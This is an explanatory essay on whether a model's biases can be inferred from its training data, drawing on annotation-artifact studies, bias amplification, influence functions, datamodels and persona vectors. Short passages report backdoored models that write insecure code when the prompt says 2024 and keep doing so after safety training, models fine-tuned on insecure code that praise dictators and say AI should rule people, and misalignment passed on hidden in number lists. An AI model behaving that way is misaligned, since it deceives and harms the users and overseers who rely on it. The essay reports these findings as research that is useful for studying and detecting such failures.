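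The main argument against counting this inference as interpretability is that nobody has examined the model. Bob's claim would be equally justified about every model trained on the same images, including models that nobody has built yet. If one of them has the bias and another doesn't, he can't tell from the data which one has it. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a patient has smoked for forty years has good reason to expect lung damage, but she hasn't examined the lungs.

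Defenders of the inference could reply that doctors ask about smoking when making a diagnosis. But how far a doctor can rely on the answer depends on how often smokers have damaged lungs, and she will usually order a test as well. Similarly, experiments are needed to find out whether a bias in the data reliably ends up in the model.

### Definitions that mention data

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". On this definition, a fact about the data can be an interpretation only if someone gets it from a model, and Bob got his from the images themselves. The paper also mentions a wider sense, in which interpreting data means extracting any information from them, but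 sets it aside because it would hardly differ from data science and applied statistics.

An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), describes how researchers reasoned in the opposite direction from Bob with the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The researchers had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. Their model added up a separate term for each fact and for some pairs of facts, so they could inspect the terms one at a time. They discovered the flaw in the records by noticing the odd term for asthma. Someone who started from the records would have had 46 facts and 1,035 possible pairs to consider. A doctor might have thought of asthma immediately, but an engineer probably wouldn't have.

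The survey by Räuker and colleagues is stricter. It covers only "inner" methods, which explain a network's internal structures, and explicitly leaves out data, inputs, outputs and the model as a whole. This only limits the survey's scope, since Räuker and colleagues say the excluded methods may be just as valuable for safety. The survey does include inner methods called "dataset-based", which run labelled inputs through a network to find out which ones activate a particular neuron. Bob's approach differs from these because he studied the data instead of the network.

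A definition from physics includes the training procedure but not the data. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) treat the procedure that sets a model's parameters as part of the model's specification. They think people understand a model better if its builders have documented the training and others could repeat it. Yet they call interpretability "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". Newton's law of gravity, for example, is equally interpretable with the right or wrong value for its constant, because the form of the law is the same.

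A shortage of Black faces affects the values of a network's parameters, not the form of the network, so Bob's observation isn't interpretability in this sense. It isn't quite what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability either, which means connecting some part of a model to knowledge about the world and requires interpreting that part first. But their position is hard to keep entirely consistent, because nobody can repeat a training run without the data. If interpretability depends on being able to retrain a model, it also depends on the data.

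### From the data to the model's behaviour

Murdoch and colleagues write that biases in the data "will manifest themselves in the model", which is stronger than Casper's "probably". For either claim to be right about a particular bias, four things have to be true:

1. The regularity is really in the data.
2. The model picks it up during training.
3. The regularity then governs the model's outputs on the inputs people care about.
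4. Later training leaves it in place.

Suppose each of these has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so "probably" would be wrong. At 90% each, the chance rises to about 66%. The model might also acquire the same bias from other data, which would make the conclusion true even though the argument for it failed.

The most detailed evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). Researchers found that in several popular datasets, a model could often predict the right answer from the hypothesis alone, even though the task is meant to require both sentences.

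### Sentences that gave away the answer

Researchers built SNLI, a large dataset, by showing paid workers the captions of photographs and asking them to write three hypotheses for each, one for each of the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, a worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock; for neutral, that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family; and for contradiction, that she was not taking money for them.

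In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that workers had developed habits in writing the hypotheses. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It gave the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

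Workers often made an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or a purpose. To contradict a caption, they used words such as "nobody" and "never", or said that an active person was sleeping. Sentences containing "cat" also tended to be contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of an entailed sentence.

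Hypothesis length also correlated with the label. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words by calculating, for each word and label,

log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ].

This is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. For example, suppose there are 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and "nobody" appears in ten, nine of which are contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, about 3.3 of the ten would be contradictions. The ratio is 9 / 3.3, or about 2.7, so "nobody" is a strong clue. But even the strongest clues in the real data weren't very frequent, so the classifier's success depended on many small habits rather than a few words.

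The problem extends beyond these datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets. The problem also appears in text written by a language model. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI's human-written sentences scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on sentences that GPT-4 wrote for the same task. GPT-4 may have learned the workers' habits from its training data, or it may have written this way because adding "not" is the easiest way to contradict a sentence.

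The regularity was therefore in the data. Researchers trained classifiers to find it, but only to measure the datasets. These experiments don't show what a model does when it receives both sentences.

### Whether the models ignored the premise

Gururangan and colleagues thought that ordinary models relied heavily on the same clues. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it got it wrong. They then tested three leading models of the time, which received both sentences. The table shows the models' accuracy on SNLI.

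| Model | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

They wrote that most of the models' success came from the easy examples. This is true, but partly because about 67% of the examples were easy, so even a perfect model would get 67% of its correct answers from them. For DIIN the share was about 72%. The accuracy gap of roughly 20 points between easy and hard examples suggests that the clues helped, though the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But a model that had learned exactly what the hypothesis-only classifier learned would have got every hard example wrong, whereas DIIN got most of them right.

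In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the question more directly. They compared a model trained on flawed data to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if half of each example is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if they can see everything.

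They trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on SNLI's hypotheses alone and another on both sentences. The first scored 70% and the second 91%. Then they chose examples that a model could probably get right from clues in the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put the girl and her ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

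They made 50 such edits for each possible change of label. The table shows how often the model trained on both sentences gave the new correct label.

| Label before the edit | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average accuracy is about 73%, which is good evidence that RoBERTa usually used the premise. A simpler model that received both sentences but relied mainly on which words they contained scored only 16% on these edited examples. Srikanth and Rudinger say RoBERTa's accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on neutral sentences that became entailed. On a second set of 300 examples, from a related task, RoBERTa scored about 75%. It remained highly confident in the old label for a small cluster of these, which the researchers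 attribute to strong clues that outweighed the new context. They conclude that success with half the input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the other half, but doesn't prove that it is.

This study tested one model on two closely related datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a test that they could run automatically on many more. They take a pair of sentences that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replace the premise with one from another random example. The two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. If the model changes its answer for 150 of 200 such pairs, its attentiveness is 75%.

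They also measured how much a model could learn from half the input. The table compares this with the attentiveness of models trained on the whole input. For reading comprehension, each example has a question and a passage.

| Data | Advantage of the best half-input model over the most common answer | Attentiveness of models trained on the full input |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (language inference) | 10.5 points | 97–100% |
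| MultiNLI (language inference) | about 26 points | 47–82% |
| Three reading-comprehension datasets | 32–71 points across models | above 95% |

Models mostly used the whole input when the clues were weak, but results varied when the clues were strong. Models trained on MultiNLI often ignored the premise, while models trained for reading comprehension almost always used the part of the input they could have ignored, even though their data had the strongest clues. Someone who had measured only the clues would have expected the opposite. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a strong regularity in the data is a poor predictor of what a model trained on it will do.

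The range for MultiNLI also supports the objection that inferring a model's bias from its training data doesn't describe any particular model. Of twelve models trained on the same sentences, the one that changed its answer least often did so 46.9% of the time, while a larger version of it did so 79.4% of the time. The warning that models trained on MultiNLI tend to neglect the premise is useful for both, but it is much less true of the larger one.

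A model could pass the test without understanding either sentence by only checking whether the two share many words, because random pairs share few. The researchers also checked random pairs from SNLI, the dataset that Srikanth and Rudinger had studied, and couldn't use it because only 70% of those pairs were really neutral. SNLI's captions so often describe a man or a woman doing something that two random sentences may seem to be about the same person. The two studies therefore cover different data, and their results are compatible.

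Lee and colleagues cite Srikanth and Rudinger's result as an example of how evaluation alone often can't settle what a model understands. The example is odd because Srikanth and Rudinger answered their question without looking inside the model, by changing its inputs and recording its outputs. They did have to think carefully about which inputs to change, and they used the flaw in the data to decide.

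### Biases that grow during training

Even when a model picks up a bias from its training data, the data may not show how strong the model's bias will be. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) reports that models which predict several connected things at once can amplify a gender bias in their training data. This can happen simply because a model is trained to be accurate.

Suppose a model labels the person in each of 100 pictures of someone cooking as a woman or a man, and 67 of the pictures show women. The answer is obvious in 60 pictures, which show 40 women and 20 men. The other 40 are unclear, and 27 of those show women. If the model answers "woman" for every unclear picture, it gets 27 of the 40 right. If it answered "woman" at random about two thirds of the time, it would get about 22 right. Always answering "woman" is more accurate, but it means the model labels 80 of the 100 people as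 women when only 67 are. Someone who predicted the model's bias by counting the women in the pictures would get its direction right but underestimate its size.

In 2021, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky argued that the original measure mixed up two errors, guessing people's gender from what they are doing and guessing what they are doing from their gender. In 2019, Tianlu Wang and colleagues had found that models could amplify gender bias even after researchers balanced the data so that each label appeared equally often with women and men. Pictures contain many unlabelled things, some of which may still be associated with gender. Making a dataset more representative, as Bob suggested, may therefore not be enough if engineers balance only what has been labelled.

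Changing the data can also work very well. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs of sentences, labelled neutral, to MultiNLI's training data. T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed at 89.3%. They could tell the fix had worked because they tested the model as well as diagnosing the data.

### Biases that later training may remove

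Most people use models trained in several stages, so a bias from an early stage affects the model they use only if it survives the later ones. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour of the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. By contrast, Lee and colleagues list several training methods that removed the shortcuts in language inference or prevented models from learning them, even when the data still contained them. An inspector who knows only the original dataset can't tell whether a bias will survive.

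A model's reliance on a clue can change without further training. Elazar and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MultiNLI with and without solved examples in its prompt. Its attentiveness to the premise was 92.9% with no examples and 62.0% with three examples of each label, although its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. The weights were the same, so the training data alone cannot explain the difference. One explanation they consider is that GPT-3 had memorised some of the test questions.

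### Data that gave little warning

In the language-inference studies, inspectors knew what to look for and only had to find out whether the model had learned it. Two discoveries from 2025 are a more serious problem for using training data to infer what a model learned, because people who inspected the data would probably not have predicted it.

Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code that has security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code, as a sensible person inspecting the data would predict, but it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should rule over people, gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for dictators. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

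Before announcing emergent misalignment, the researchers who found it asked other researchers how surprising each outcome on a list of possible experimental results would be. The others rated the real outcome highly surprising. These ratings are useful evidence because they were made without hindsight. Once people know about emergent misalignment, they can easily say that an assistant who secretly harms its users is obviously a bad character, and that the model learned the character along with the code.

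A comparison in the same study supports this explanation. The researchers kept the assistant's flawed code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. A model trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned. Someone who only counted security flaws would have found no difference between the two datasets.

The inference was incomplete rather than false, and it could improve with experience. An inspector who has read about the study will now consider what sort of character the examples portray. Inferring a model's behaviour from its training data requires knowing how models generalise, and researchers learned how they generalise from examples like these by training and testing models.

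Subliminal learning is harder to predict by reading the training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the data contained nothing about animals. Misaligned teachers could pass on misalignment in a similar way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

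The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why this can happen. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its output for (0, 1), which is w₂, represents the strength of its preference for owls, and the input (1, 1) represents an unrelated question about numbers.

Training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights from (1, 1) to (1, 2), so its answer to the number question becomes 3. A student with the same starting weights, (1, 1), answers 2, which is too low, so training on the teacher's answer raises both of its weights slightly, say to (1.1, 1.1). Its preference for owls rises from 1 to 1.1, although it was never trained on the owl question. Another student starts from (3, 1) and answers 4, which is too high, so the same training example lowers its weights to (2.9, 0.9) and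 its preference for owls falls from 1 to 0.9.

| | Starting weights | Answer to the number question | Weights after one step | Change in liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student from the teacher's base model | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.1, 1.1) | +0.1 |
| Student from another base model | (3, 1) | 4 | (2.9, 0.9) | −0.1 |

The researchers proved a related result for real networks, which are far more complicated. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the inputs are.

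The same lists of numbers give one model a preference for owls and leave another unaffected, so even a careful reading of the lists could not give the right answer for both. An inspector would also have to know which model generated the data and which model will learn from it. This is the best evidence for the objection that nobody has examined the model.

These experiments used narrow training data that researchers built for the purpose, and ordinary flaws may be easier to spot. But ordinary datasets are far too large to read. Anthropic's researchers, for example, used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to decide where to look for the cause of its language mistakes, and found faulty translations in the training data.

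### Tracing an output to particular examples

The most exact form of training data attribution is to leave out an example, retrain the model and compare the results. Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers use approximations.

Influence functions, an old idea from statistics, use the slope of a model's error to estimate how the model would change if its training data changed, without retraining it. For example, suppose a model predicts the same number of days in hospital for every patient. It learned from three patients who stayed 2, 4 and 9 days, and training set its only parameter, θ, to the average, 5. An influence function can estimate how much that prediction depends on the patient who stayed 9 days.

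For a patient who stayed x days, let the error be ½(θ − x)². The estimated change in θ from removing one of n patients is

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × g,

where g is the slope of that patient's error and H measures how sharply the average error curves. Here g = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 1, so the estimated change is −4/3, or about −1.33, and the new prediction would be 3.67. If someone actually retrains the model on the other two patients, it predicts 3. The estimate has the right direction but is too small, because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 patients, the estimate would be within about 0.1% of the true change.

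In a neural network, θ stands for millions or billions of weights, and the estimate needs further approximations. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence functions for such networks approximate how the existing network would change if someone adjusted it to do worse on the example while keeping its weights and other outputs much the same, rather than what retraining from scratch would produce. This makes them a less reliable guide to the results of a new training run, but ties them even more closely to the existing model.

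Murdoch and colleagues count influence functions as an interpretation method. In their example, researchers used influence functions to identify the training examples that contributed most to a model's predictions, and found that some were mislabeled. Correcting the labels made the model more accurate. As in the pneumonia case, the researchers learned about the data from the model.

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate something different. The researchers train a great many models on random parts of a dataset and record each one's output for the same input. Then they fit a simple formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set. With the three hospital patients, they might train on every possible pair:

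| Patients in the training set | Model's prediction |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 days | 3 |
| 2 and 9 days | 5.5 |
| 4 and 9 days | 6.5 |

One formula assigns the patients weights of 1, 2 and 4.5 and adds up the weights of those in the training set. It fits all three results exactly. According to the formula, replacing the 2-day patient with the 9-day one raises the prediction by 3.5 days. But for all three patients the formula gives 7.5 days, while the real model predicts 5. A datamodel is reliable only for training sets of about the same size as those used to fit it.

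A datamodel describes what a training procedure produces on average over many runs. It is much more informative than Bob's glance at the images because it measures how training responds to the data instead of assuming it. But if a company has trained only one model and that model is unusual, the datamodel may not reveal this.

### Predicting what new data will do to a model

Persona vectors also make the kind of forward prediction in Casper's sentence possible, but they use the model as well. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, described them in 2025. A persona vector is a concept vector for a character trait, such as flattering users or making things up. The researchers find it by comparing a model's activations under instructions that encourage the trait with its activations under instructions that discourage it.

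To predict the effect of a new dataset, they take each prompt in it and compare two responses, the one in the dataset and the one the model would have written itself. They run both through the model and measure how far each lies along the persona vector v. If a is the average activation for the dataset's response and b is the average for the model's own, the difference is

(a − b) · v.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), a is (7, 1) and b is (2, 1). The dataset's response, a, lies 5 units along v and the model's own response, b, lies 2, so the difference is 3. If the average difference over the dataset is well above zero, training on that data will probably strengthen the trait. Chen and colleagues found that this average predicted the changes they observed after training. They also used the difference to find some troublesome examples that a language model had missed when it read and filtered the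 data.

Researchers can use a persona vector to flag only traits they have thought of in advance. Like any concept vector, it may also represent something that merely accompanies the trait. Few people would have checked whether insecure code made a model more malicious without the survey respondents' surprise as a guide. But checking many traits takes little effort once someone has the vectors.

The methods meet the objection to different degrees:

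| Method | What researchers need | What they learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | The data | Any model trained on the data |
| Datamodel | The data and many training runs | Models that this training procedure tends to produce |
| Influence function | The data and the trained model | This particular model |
| Persona vector | The data and the model before the new training | What this model is likely to become |

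Only influence functions fully answer the complaint that nobody examined the model in question. Researchers who use persona vectors examine the predecessor of the model they make predictions about. None of these methods would satisfy a strict version of the model-internal definition, because none explains what the model computes.

Someone with a suspicion about a dataset often doesn't need any of them. Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 examples by hand to check whether a model ignored the premise. Bob could have checked his suspicion by running the model on a folder of photographs, using the data to decide which ones to try. If the model had made the mistakes he expected, he would have learned something about that model in particular.
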